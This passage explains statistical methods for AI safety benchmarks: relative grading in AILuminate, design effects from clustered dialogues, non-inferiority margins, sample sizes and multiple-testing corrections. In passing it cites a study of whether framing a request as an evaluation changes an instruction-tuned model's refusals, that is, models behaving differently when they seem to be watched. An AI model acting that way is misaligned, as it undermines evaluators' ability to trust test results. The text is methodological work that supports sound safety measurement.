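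"Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons" uses a fixed limit only for the best grade, which requires at most 0.1 percent unsafe replies. The other four grades depend on the ratio between a model's share of unsafe replies and a reference model's. A model with at most half the reference's share gets "moderate-low risk", and one with more than four times the reference's share gets "high risk". The paper also considers fixed limits for these grades, such as 25 percent unsafe replies for "high risk", but there was little evidence for where to put them. Ranking the models would have penalised a safe model tested alongside safer ones.

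To avoid relying on one model, Vidgen and colleagues chose three openly available models and, in each category, used the one with the most unsafe replies as the reference. This makes the reference lenient, even if the three are equally safe. If each had a true average of seven unsafe replies in a category, the worst of the three would typically have about nine by chance.

The reference shares were also very small, from 0.3 percent for indiscriminate weapons to 3.0 percent for sex-related crimes. The weapons category had 2,290 prompts, so its reference was about seven unsafe replies. A model with 28 unsafe replies would have four times as many, which is the border of "high risk". If we treat both counts as samples of independent replies, the 95 percent interval for the true ratio is about 1.7 to 11. A ratio of 1.7 would earn a much better grade. Vidgen and colleagues warned against using the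 v0.5 grades to judge the safety of any system.

The full benchmark, AILuminate, has 12 hazard categories and kept the idea of a relative grade. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how version 1.0 sets the reference. MLCommons takes the two tested systems that perform best among those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse score of the two. The grades are:

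| Grade | Share of violating replies |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 percent |
| Very Good | At most half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's share |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's share |

MLCommons gives essentially the same scale on its current page for the benchmark family, and a draft version for jailbreak attacks uses the same grading logic.

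MLCommons took the reference from the worse of two small open systems' scores, so by design both systems get "Good" or better. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the results page for English, lists 15 systems from 2024. Four have "Very Good", eight "Good", two "Fair" and one "Poor". Gemma 2 9b, a small open model, has "Very Good", which means that it had at most half as many violations as the reference. It must therefore be the better of the two systems. If MLCommons had used the better score, every ratio to the reference would have at least doubled, and the system that set the reference would have dropped from "Good" to "Fair" or "Poor" with the same replies.

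The French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists only three systems. The two small open models, Gemma 2 9b and Phi 3.5 Mini, are both graded "Good". If MLCommons tested no other small open systems in French, they would have received that grade under the rule however many violations they had. Gemma's lower grade in French does not show that it is less safe in French than in English, because each language has its own reference score.

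### Uncertainty in the grades

AILuminate assigns grades from the observed ratio, without testing whether it differs from a grade boundary. Ghosh and colleagues name three sources of error: the choice of prompts, random variation in a system's replies, and mistakes by the automated judge. They calculate error bands only for the judge's mistakes, which they consider the largest source, and report that a band can span several grades. The English results table gives each system a grade without an interval, and the page describes the uncertainty in words, as "substantial".

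The effect of sampling alone depends on the number of violations. The official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard category. Suppose a system and the reference both have a true violation rate of 1 percent, so each averages ten violations per category. If violations occur independently, the system will get "Fair" or worse by chance about 20 percent of the time and "Very Good" about 8 percent of the time. The overall grade is much steadier because it uses all 12,000 prompts. The system and the reference would then average 120 violations each, and the chance of a drop to "Fair" is about 0.1 percent. A buyer should therefore give far more weight to the overall grade than to a one-step difference in a single hazard.

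Judge errors don't shrink as the number of prompts grows. Ghosh and colleagues designed the judge to miss few violations, so it flags many safe replies. They argue that this distorts the grades much less than the raw scores, because the judge makes the same mistakes on the reference. That holds for missed violations, since the ratio would be unchanged if the judge missed a fifth of them in both systems. But false alarms add a similar amount to both shares, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

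Suppose the reference truly violates the standard in 1 percent of replies and a tested system in 4 percent, giving a ratio of 4 and a grade of "Poor". If the judge also flags 1 percent of safe replies, the measured shares are about 2 and 5 percent, so the ratio falls to 2.5 and the system gets "Fair". False alarms can also lower the grade of a very safe system. A system with a true share of 0.4 percent should get "Very Good", but its measured ratio is 0.7, which is only "Good". The difference between two shares is much less sensitive to false alarms than their ratio, so reporting it next to the grade would help.

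### References that change

Once a company retires a reference model, nobody can run it on new scenarios, so a paired comparison is possible only on the old scenarios and only if someone kept its score on each one. If only the average score remains, the evaluator can still run a two-sample test as long as the standard error was reported too. Otherwise, the evaluator has to rely on worst-case assumptions. Teams that expect to use a model as a reference should therefore store its replies as well as its scores.

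Stored replies also help when the judge changes. Suppose the old judge gave the reference model a mean of 7.0, and a new judge is 0.4 points stricter. A new model that is just as good will average 6.6 and seem worse, and with enough dialogues the difference will be highly significant. A two-sample test doesn't solve this, because it accounts for random error but not for a shift in the scale. The evaluator has to rescore the old replies with the new judge. For dialogues with a simulated user, an update to the simulator causes the same kind of shift, but rescoring can't remove it because the old conversations would have gone differently with the new simulator.

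AILuminate handles such changes with strict labels. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, which covers version 1.1, any change that affects how a chatbot turns a prompt into a reply makes it a different system, even if the change is only a new system prompt or temperature setting. Each official score applies to one release of the benchmark, and MLCommons expects to add or replace prompts over time. Scores from different releases therefore can't be compared directly, and the labels don't provide a way to link them.

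The reference is also meant to change over time. Ghosh and colleagues expect the best small open systems to become safer, which will raise the standard. A system with 1.2 percent violations is "Good" against a reference of 1.0 percent and "Fair" against a later reference of 0.6 percent, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. A changing reference suits a buyer who wants to compare a system with what is available now. To find out whether systems are becoming safer, a researcher would need the violation rates themselves, measured with the same prompts and judge.

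A group average depends on which models are in the group, and including the tested model pulls the average toward that model's score. With k models in the group, the gap between a model and the group average is (1 − 1/k) times its gap to the average of the others. Suppose a model averages 7.6 and four others average 7.0. The average of all five is 7.12, so the gap shrinks from 0.6 to 0.48 points. With 12 dialogues and an SD of 0.8, a one-sample t-test gives a p-value of 0.062 against 7.12, compared with 0.025 against 7.0.

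Both p-values ignore the error in the average. If all five models ran the same scenarios, the evaluator can subtract the other four models' average from the tested model's score on each scenario and use a paired t-test. Including the tested model in the average would not change the test result, because it shrinks the mean difference and its standard error by the same factor. But it would understate the gap, so the average of the other four is the better reference.

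## When do dialogues count as independent observations?

The t-test and the sign test both treat each dialogue as an independent observation. Dialogues aren't independent when they share something that pushes their scores in the same direction, such as a scenario that is hard for the model. The sign test doesn't need normally distributed scores, but it still requires independence because it calculates probabilities as if each sign were a separate coin toss. Six pluses out of six give a p-value of 0.031, but if the six dialogues are reruns of one scenario and the model replies almost identically each time, the evaluator effectively has only one observation.

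Turns in the same dialogue share the text that came before them, and branches of a dialogue share its opening. Dialogues can also be related because benchmark designers rerun scenarios, reuse personas and templates, and translate one dialogue into several languages. Statisticians call each group of related observations a cluster.

### Ten scenarios with ten dialogues each

The damage depends on the size of the clusters and on the intraclass correlation, ρ. This is the share of the total variance in scores that lies between clusters rather than within them. It is 0 if dialogues from the same scenario are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they always get the same score. With m dialogues per cluster, the variance of the mean score is larger than the usual formula assumes by a factor of

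1 + (m − 1)ρ

This factor is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. If clusters differ in size, using their average size gives a reasonable approximation.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10 dialogues in each of 10 scenarios, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 100 dialogues are worth about 27 independent ones. The true standard error is √3.7, or 1.92, times the one in the t-test. A test at the 5 percent level therefore rejects a true null hypothesis about 31 percent of the time. Spreading the same 100 dialogues over more scenarios reduces the problem:

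| Scenarios × dialogues in each | Design effect | Effective number of dialogues | False-positive rate of an ordinary t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 5 percent |
| 50 × 2 | 1.3 | 77 | 9 percent |
| 20 × 5 | 2.2 | 45 | 19 percent |
| 10 × 10 | 3.7 | 27 | 31 percent |

The sign test has its own ρ, because it uses only the signs. If the scores are normally distributed with a ρ of 0.3, the signs have a correlation of about 0.19 within a scenario. With 10 dialogues in each of 10 scenarios, this correlation raises the sign test's false-positive rate from 3.5 percent to about 20 percent. A paired comparison uses the ρ of the paired differences, as in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026). This ρ can be lower than the ρ of the scores, because subtracting one model's score from the other's removes the effect of difficulty that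 both models share.

A ρ of 0.3 is realistic for some measures. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, ran 213 scenarios five times each. Differences between scenarios explained 27 to 31 percent of the variance in task completion, but almost none in some other measures. Evaluators therefore need to estimate ρ for the score they are testing.

### Translations, passages and templates

Instead of estimating ρ first, an evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends when questions come in related groups. Each score's deviation is its difference from the overall mean. The evaluator adds up the deviations in each cluster, squares each cluster's total and calculates

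clustered standard error = √(sum of squared cluster totals) / n

where n is the number of dialogues. If two dialogues in a cluster are both one point above the mean, their total is 2 and its square is 4. Treated separately, they would contribute only 1 + 1. If one is a point above the mean and the other a point below, they cancel out. The formula thus increases the standard error when scores in a cluster rise and fall together.

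Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM asks the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. The last two columns below follow from his ratios of the two standard errors. The values of ρ are approximate for DROP and RACE-H because the number of questions per passage varies.

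| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Clustered standard error divided by ordinary one | Implied ρ | False-positive rate without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | about 16 | 3.05 | about 0.5 | 52 percent |
| RACE-H | about 3 | 1.10 | about 0.1 | 7 percent |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 | 30 percent |

Multilingual safety benchmarks could have the same problem as MGSM. Translating 100 dialogues into ten languages produces 1,000 scores, but with the same ρ they would be equivalent to only about 280 independent scores.

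Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly confidence intervals can fail on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each template for a school mathematics problem into many variants. A small mathematics model answered the problems. Qiu then drew sets of 100 problems from 100, 50, 20 or 10 templates, 1,000 times for each number of templates, and counted how often a nominal 95 percent interval contained the model's score on the whole pool of problems.

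| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score, in percentage points | Coverage of the ordinary interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92 percent | 97 percent |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69 percent | 93 percent |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51 percent | 85 percent |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the score's true spread more than tripled. The last column uses a bootstrap that resamples whole templates instead of single problems. This helped a great deal, but ten templates are too few to estimate accurately how much templates differ.

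These data come from one model on a mathematics benchmark, where templates explained about three quarters of the variance in its success. Safety dialogues may have a much lower ρ, particularly when a simulated user takes each conversation in a different direction. Qiu also studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where the median share of variance between repositories was only 3.4 percent. The design effect applies to safety dialogues too, but the drop to 51 percent coverage is specific to the mathematics benchmark and the model tested on it.

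### Which groups are clusters?

The right cluster is usually the unit that the evaluator would sample again to repeat the study with new material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, all its paraphrases and every reply to any of them as one cluster. By this rule, one set of 195 prompt identifiers contained only 75 independent prompts.

Test items that look independent can share a source. GSM-Symbolic has 250 templates in three difficulty levels, all derived from the same 100 questions. Qiu first separated his pilot data from his test data by template, then found that most of the pilot's original questions also appeared in the test data at another difficulty level. He repeated the analysis with no question in both sets. Similarly, if a dialogue benchmark has "easy" and "hard" versions of the same scenario, those versions belong to one cluster.

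A group of dialogues with similar scores isn't a cluster in this sense if the benchmark fixes the group's share of the dialogues. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. Ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58 percent of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulties varied from draw to draw, but 99 percent of the time when the mix was fixed. Likewise, if a tenth of a safety benchmark's dialogues are always about privacy, those dialogues may get similar scores, but their number doesn't vary by chance. Treating the fixed categories as a random sample would make the interval too wide for a claim about that mix.

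### Turns, conversations or user profiles?

An evaluator who scores every reply can easily collect thousands of scores from a few dozen conversations. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, examined 11,639 pairs of user and chatbot turns from 202 conversations. He calculated 66 measures for each pair, such as how far the wording had moved since the previous turn, and tested whether they were related to labels of manipulative behaviour. For a measure whose correlation between consecutive turns is r, he estimated the effective number of turns as

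n × (1 − r) / (1 + r)

For running totals, r was 0.93 and the 11,639 pairs were equivalent to about 435 independent observations. For measures of change from one turn to the next, r was as low as 0.06 and nearly all the pairs counted as independent.

Schessl found 81 significant relationships when he pooled all the turns. Only 47 remained significant after he corrected for dependence between turns and resampled whole conversations, a drop of 42 percent. He also surveyed about 30 papers with turn-level statistics, and 26 of them did not correct for this dependence.

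Some of the 34 lost relationships may have been real, because a stricter test also misses real ones. In a similar analysis with 50 conversations held back, 57 percent of the relationships that had survived correction appeared again, compared with 30 percent of those that hadn't. The 42 percent figure is also specific to this data set, which came from only five users. Conversations by the same person may resemble one another, and resampling conversations doesn't account for this.

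In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression, with six intents, such as seeking reassurance. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations and 6,329 turns. Language-model judges scored each turn and each conversation. An evaluator testing one chatbot's mean score could therefore treat about 700 turns, 90 conversations or 30 simulated users as the observations.

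Turns are the wrong unit for a claim about conversations because turns within a conversation are dependent and because conversations that fail quickly can contribute fewer of them. In the audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the simulated user ended a conversation after ten turns or as soon as it judged that the chatbot had failed. Suppose one conversation stops after two turns that score 3 and 9 for concerning behaviour, and another has ten turns that each score 1. The average over the 12 turns is 1.8, but the average of the two conversation means is 3.5. Pooling the turns would make the chatbot look safer because its failures were quick. The audit compared chatbots by their conversation-level scores, and continuing the stopped conversations to ten turns hardly changed its outcomes.

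The 90 conversations aren't independent either, because each profile appears three times. Over all combinations of profile and chatbot, the correlation ρ between the three runs was 0.75. This would give a design effect of 2.5, so the 90 conversations would provide as much information as 36 independent ones. The correct ρ for a single chatbot may be quite different, because part of the 0.75 reflects differences between chatbots. An evaluator can avoid the issue by averaging the three runs for each profile and testing the 30 means. Some profiles share vulnerabilities and intents, however, so they are only roughly a sample of 30 separate users.

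Weilnhammer and colleagues compared differences in conversation scores between chatbots with the variation among the three runs. This is valid for a claim about these 30 profiles, but a claim about vulnerable users in general would also have to account for which profiles were in the study.

### 2,048 paths from one prompt

The gap between the number of scores and the number of independent observations is especially large when conversations branch. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three models with two harmful starting prompts. The tested model wrote two replies to the prompt, a simulated user wrote two follow-ups to each reply, and both sides kept branching until the eleventh message after the prompt. This gives each tree 2¹¹, or 2,048, complete paths. They built ten trees with different random seeds for each model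 and prompt, and a safety classifier labelled every reply.

Half of the paths in a tree begin with the same first reply, so one bad opening can affect 1,024 of them. Two paths that separate only at the end share ten of their eleven messages. To test the share of safe replies at the final level, an evaluator should calculate one share per tree, which gives ten independent values for each model and prompt rather than 20,480.

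In a second experiment, Salmani and Lewis followed single paths to the 101st message, with 50 conversations under each of 50 seeds for each combination of model and prompt. Each of these 2,500 conversations contained 51 replies from the tested model, so the classifier gave 127,500 labels for each combination. However, the study had only two starting prompts.

Separately generated trees are independent observations when the claim is about how a model responds to one particular prompt, and more seeds make that estimate more precise. When the claim is about harmful requests in general, the sample size is the number of requests, which is two here regardless of how many seeds are used. Salmani and Lewis claim only that safety can decline in long conversations, and they do not estimate how common this is across harmful requests.

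Branching can also make a comparison more precise if the evaluator pairs branches that share an opening. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot had given a concerning reply and continued each one in two ways, once with the original reply and once with a safer rewrite. They then ran a paired t-test with one difference per conversation. The safer rewrite lowered the concern score of the chatbot's next reply (t = −9.33).

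Those differences may still be related, because one profile could supply up to 24 conversations (three with each of eight chatbots). In the worst case, all 24 would give the same information and the design effect would be 24. Dividing t by √24 would leave about −1.9, which isn't quite significant. Complete dependence is very unlikely, but a test on profile averages would have shown whether the result is significant despite any dependence within profiles.

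### What reruns add

Language models often give different replies to the same input, so evaluators run each scenario several times. The reruns make each scenario's score more precise but do not add scenarios. Miller separates the two sources of variation. If an evaluator runs each of n scenarios K times, the variance of the mean score is

(variance between scenarios + variance within scenarios / K) / n

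The variance between scenarios is how much their long-run average scores differ. The variance within scenarios is how much the score changes from run to run, averaged over the scenarios. Running each scenario more times reduces only the error that within-scenario variance adds to the mean score.

In Miller's example, a model's chance of passing is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across scenarios. The variance between scenarios is then 1/12 and the variance within them is 1/6, so ρ is 1/3. Running each scenario twice instead of once cuts the variance of the mean by a third, four runs cut it by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of scenarios, with one run each, takes as many dialogues as running each original scenario twice, but cuts the variance by half. Adding scenarios is therefore better than repeating them,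 unless writing a scenario takes much more effort than running one.

The same limit applies to repeated ratings from a judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item from language models and found values of ρ between 0.50 and 0.93 on one benchmark. Ten ratings therefore gave only as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, because a judge that rates an answer wrongly once tends to do so again.

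The evaluator should average the reruns within each scenario and run the t-test on the scenario averages. With 20 scenarios and five runs each, n is 20. Miller warns that a standard error calculated from all 100 answers would be wrong, because answers to the same question aren't independent. A safety report should still give the number of runs and the number of severe failures, because a scenario's average can hide one dangerous run.

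### Correcting each test

Suppose an evaluator runs ten dialogues in each of ten scenarios. In six scenarios, six dialogues score above the reference (pluses) and four score below it (minuses). In the other four scenarios, all ten dialogues are minuses. The total is 36 pluses and 64 minuses. The evaluator wants to know whether the true share of pluses differs from one half.

| Analysis | Two-sided p-value |
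|---|---|
| Sign test on all 100 dialogues | 0.007 |
| Clustered standard error with the normal curve | 0.13 |
| T-test on the ten scenarios' shares of pluses | 0.19 |
| Flipping the signs of whole scenarios | 0.18 |
| Sign test on the ten scenarios, by majority | 0.75 |

The first result greatly overstates the evidence, because the four bad scenarios account for 40 of the 64 minuses. The simplest correction is a t-test on scenario shares, but it gives each scenario equal weight, so it no longer tests the average over dialogues if scenarios have different numbers of them. With a clustered standard error, each dialogue keeps its original weight.

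To flip signs by scenario, the evaluator first subtracts the number of minuses from the number of pluses in each scenario. The result is +2 in six scenarios and −10 in four, for a total of −28. Of the 1,024 ways to reverse the signs of whole scenarios, 18 percent give a total at least as far from zero. Fan and colleagues similarly flipped the average differences of whole problems. Like the Wilcoxon test, this method assumes symmetry, so it suits paired differences better than scores against a fixed reference.

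The majority method is right only for testing a claim about most scenarios, because it counts scenarios rather than dialogues. Six of the ten scenarios have more pluses than minuses, so the result leans towards the model being above the reference, although most dialogues are below it.

Mixed models are more flexible. They estimate how far each scenario or persona is above or below the average and treat these offsets as random draws from a common distribution. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbots and users with delusions, includes offsets for both the persona and the conversation. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) includes them for medical questions and for language models. Mixed models are useful when groups overlap, such as when the same personas appear in several scenarios, because averaging within each scenario doesn't account for dialogues that share a persona. But the evaluator has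 to assume a shape for the distribution of offsets, and ten scenarios are too few to check that assumption.

### When there are few clusters

Every correction depends on the number of clusters. With five scenarios, neither a two-sided sign test on scenarios nor whole-scenario sign flips can be significant at the 5 percent level. Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, which is why the normal-curve p-value in the example was 0.13 rather than 0.19. For several questions about one scenario, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered errors with a small-sample correction. A common version multiplies the standard error by √(G / (G − 1)), where G is the number of clusters, and uses a t-distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example, this gives exactly the same p-value as the t-test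 on scenario shares.

The correction can matter even with 20 clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether presenting a request as part of an evaluation changes refusals more in an instruction-tuned model than in its base version. The analysis used 1,680 trials but only 20 items, and it rightly clustered the errors by item. The p-value was 0.050 using the normal distribution, but it would be about 0.065 using a t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom.

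Data from one or two clusters contain almost no information about how clusters differ. When Qiu drew 40 programming tasks from two repositories, intervals computed by resampling whole repositories contained the true score 53 percent of the time, but they never did when the tasks came from one repository.

An evaluator who can't add scenarios can estimate ρ from earlier data. Qiu estimated it from problems based on 15 other questions and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Coverage on the sets drawn from 50, 20 and 10 templates rose to between 93 and 98 percent. This pilot took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation, so the method is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the estimate or already has suitable results. Qiu cautions that ρ is specific to a model and benchmark, so a value from one chatbot may be wrong for another.

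## What does a test result say about whether a model is safe enough?

The most common mistake in reading these tests is to take "not significantly worse than the reference" to mean "as safe as the reference". *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information* (Gong, Na and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on the same 20 questions about hand, foot and mouth disease, a common viral illness in young children. Each chatbot answered each question once, and five reviewers agreed on which answers were potentially unsafe. ChatGPT gave one such answer (5 percent), Gemini, Copilot and DeepSeek gave two each, and Doubao gave three (15 percent). Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two systems, found no significant difference between the chatbots (p = 0.797).

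This doesn't show that the five chatbots are equally safe. McNemar's exact test can't give a significant result unless two chatbots differ on at least six questions, and no two of these chatbots had more than five unsafe answers between them. So no comparison of two chatbots could have been significant. If we treat the answers as separate samples, the 95 percent interval for the gap between Doubao and ChatGPT runs from 11 points in Doubao's favour to 31 points against it. The same 20 questions were enough to find significant differences in reading difficulty on all six measures, because every answer has a readability score but few answers are unsafe.

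Gong and colleagues warn that their study was too small to establish equivalence, and Fei and colleagues give a similar warning about their thyroid study. Other researchers have been less careful. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 59 of them, the claim was based on a nonsignificant result from an ordinary test.

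Reading results this way also gives companies a reason to run small evaluations. The fewer dialogues a company tests, the less likely it is to find a statistically significant difference, even if its model is much worse than the reference.

### Testing for "not much worse"

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the model. The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest shortfall from the reference that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the model falls short by at least that much, and the evaluator needs evidence to reject it:

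t = (difference + margin) / standard error

Here the difference is the model's mean minus the reference. Suppose the margin is 0.5 points and an evaluator tests two models against a fixed reference:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dialogues | 50 | 8 |
| Difference from the reference | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Standard error | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| P-value of an ordinary two-sided test | 0.62 | 0.27 |
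| t in the non-inferiority test | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| One-sided p-value of the non-inferiority test | 0.026 | 0.58 |
| 90 percent interval for the difference | −0.44 to 0.24 | −1.55 to 0.35 |

Neither model differs significantly from the reference in an ordinary test, but only the first passes the non-inferiority test at the 5 percent level. The 90 percent interval gives the same result, because a model passes if its whole interval is above −0.5.

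The second model's failure doesn't prove it is unacceptably worse. With only 8 dialogues and the same standard error, even a model with a difference of −0.1 would have failed, with a t of 0.8. A model can also be significantly worse than the reference and still pass, as *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* points out for medical treatments. With 800 dialogues, a difference of −0.2 and a standard error of 0.05, the 95 percent interval would be −0.30 to −0.10. That model is almost certainly worse than the reference, but by less than the margin.

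An equivalence test also checks that the model isn't better than the reference by more than the margin. It consists of two one-sided tests, and the first model passes both. Safety evaluators seldom object to a model being safer than the reference, so non-inferiority is usually the right claim. An equivalence test is better suited to showing that two versions of a model are interchangeable. Both non-inferiority and equivalence tests need a margin above zero because showing exact equality would take an infinite sample, as *Through the looking glass* explains.

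For a sign test, the evaluator can lower the reference by the margin. With a reference of 7 and a margin of 0.5, each dialogue that scores above 6.5 counts as a plus, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs at least 32 pluses out of 50. If the first model's scores are normally distributed, about 31 of its 50 dialogues will score above 6.5, for a p-value of 0.059. The model would narrowly fail because the sign test has less power than the t-test for such scores. The evaluator can instead apply the margin to the share of dialogues, for example by requiring evidence that the model beats the reference in more than 40 percent of them. That takes 27 pluses out of 50, but it limits only how often the model does worse than the reference, not by how much.

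Passing a non-inferiority test means little if the benchmark is too easy to detect a real difference between models. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls this problem a lack of assay sensitivity. If every model gets nearly full marks on a set of mild dialogues, a dangerous model will pass too. An evaluator can check for this by including a model known to be unsafe and confirming that it fails.

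### Who should set the margin?

The margin is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, so it can't be derived from statistics alone. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, a guide to drug testing, says researchers should specify and justify the margin in advance, and that patients and clinicians may disagree about what is acceptable. So for a mental-health chatbot, clinicians and the people responsible for the release should agree on a margin before anyone sees the scores. The team that built the model shouldn't set it alone, because a wider margin makes the test easier to pass.

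The same guide requires the margin to be smaller than the standard treatment's established advantage over a placebo. A similar rule would work for chatbots. If the reference model scores only 0.4 points above a model with no safety training, a margin of 0.5 could let the untrained model pass.

Losses within the margin can also add up over successive releases. If each new model is compared with the one before it and is 0.4 points worse, five releases could all pass even though the fifth is 2 points worse than the original. Comparing every release with the original model prevents this.

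Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model (a smaller, cheaper version) performs as well as the original. None came with a numerical margin stated in advance. A better example is *SafeStart*, by Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), which studies models that route each piece of text through a few of many specialised subnetworks. Using fewer subnetworks makes these models faster, but on 889 requests it raised the share of harmful replies by 5.8 to 21.4 percentage points in three models. The proposed remedy reduced the rise to between 0.6 and 2.6 points. With a margin of 3 points and an analysis fixed before generation, the remedied version was non-inferior to the original in two of the three models. The third model's rise was also below 3 points, but its interval extended beyond the margin.

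Some researchers choose the margin after seeing the results. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) reports choosing its 3-point margin this way. For two model sizes, the adjusted p-value was 0.051 by one method and 0.041 by another, so a slightly wider margin could have made both significant. *PRISM* (2026) adds a 7-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the main results were known, and rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

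*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the tightest margin the data support. In the example above, this margin is 0.44 points for the first model and 1.55 for the second. Readers can compare these margins with their own limits, though a company still needs to set its limit before deciding on a release.

### Fixing the direction in advance

A two-sided test can detect a difference in either direction, while a one-sided test can detect a difference in only one. In a large sample, a t of 1.8 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.072 and a one-sided p-value of 0.036. An evaluator who chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing whether the model scored higher or lower than the reference will reject a true null hypothesis 10 percent of the time instead of 5, because a large enough difference in either direction leads to rejection. *Addressing researcher degrees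 of freedom through minP adjustment* treats such analysis choices as a form of multiple testing.

A one-sided test for improvement also can't show that the new model is worse. If the model is much worse, the p-value will be close to 1, and the formal conclusion will only be that the model isn't significantly better. A two-sided test is therefore safer when the new model could be either better or worse. Non-inferiority tests are one-sided by design, since they only check whether the new model is worse than the reference by too much.

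The evaluator should fix the significance level too. The first model's p-value is 0.0255, so it passes at the 5 percent level but narrowly fails at 2.5 percent, the level that corresponds to a 95 percent confidence interval. Medical researchers use both levels.

### How many dialogues does a comparison need?

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models on the same questions:

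n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' long-run average scores. Each σ² is one model's variance from run to run, and each K is that model's number of runs per question.

In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and the scores don't vary between runs. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points then takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations have at least 1,000. The value 1/9 repeats the mistake in his pairing example described earlier. Correcting it gives 727 questions, but his advice is still sensible because real scores usually vary between runs.

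By this formula, 20 questions are far too few to compare the health chatbots. Suppose two chatbots give unsafe answers to 5 and 15 percent of questions, and their failures are unrelated. The variance of the paired difference is then about 0.175, so detecting this 10-point gap would take about 137 questions.

When the number of questions is fixed, an evaluator can solve the formula for the smallest difference that the evaluation is likely to detect. In Miller's example, which has 198 questions and scores that vary between runs, that difference is 13.2 points with one run per question and 7.5 points with ten. Neither design is adequate for an evaluator who would be worried by a rise of 3 points.

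The sample size of a non-inferiority test also needs planning. With the standard deviation of 1.41 implied by the earlier example, a test with a margin of 0.5 needs about 50 dialogues to have an 80 percent chance of passing a model that is exactly as good as the reference. With a margin of 0.25, it needs about 200. If the model's true score is 0.1 points worse than the reference's, the same chance of passing requires about 78 dialogues with the 0.5 margin and 550 with the 0.25 margin.

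Singh calculates similar figures for equivalence tests. Two compressed versions of a model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but one was right and the other wrong on 17.7 percent of them. He estimates that an evaluator would need 2,730 problems to show equivalence within 2 points with 80 percent power. This is too low because an equivalence test has to pass at both the upper and lower limits, and his formula allows for failure at only one. With 2,730 problems, the power is about 60 percent, and reaching 80 percent takes about 3,780.

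### Sixty tests at once

A benchmark that compares 10 models with a reference in each of 6 hazard categories produces 60 tests. If no model differs from the reference in any category, testing at the 5 percent level will produce 3 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 95 percent.

The Holm correction limits the chance of any false positive to 5 percent. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/60, the second with 0.05/59 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The evaluator compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/60, finds the last one that is at or below its threshold, and counts that result and all those before it as significant.

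Suppose the six smallest p-values are 0.0002, 0.0006, 0.0015, 0.0030, 0.0040 and 0.0300, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, six results are significant. Five remain significant with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction and two with the Holm correction.

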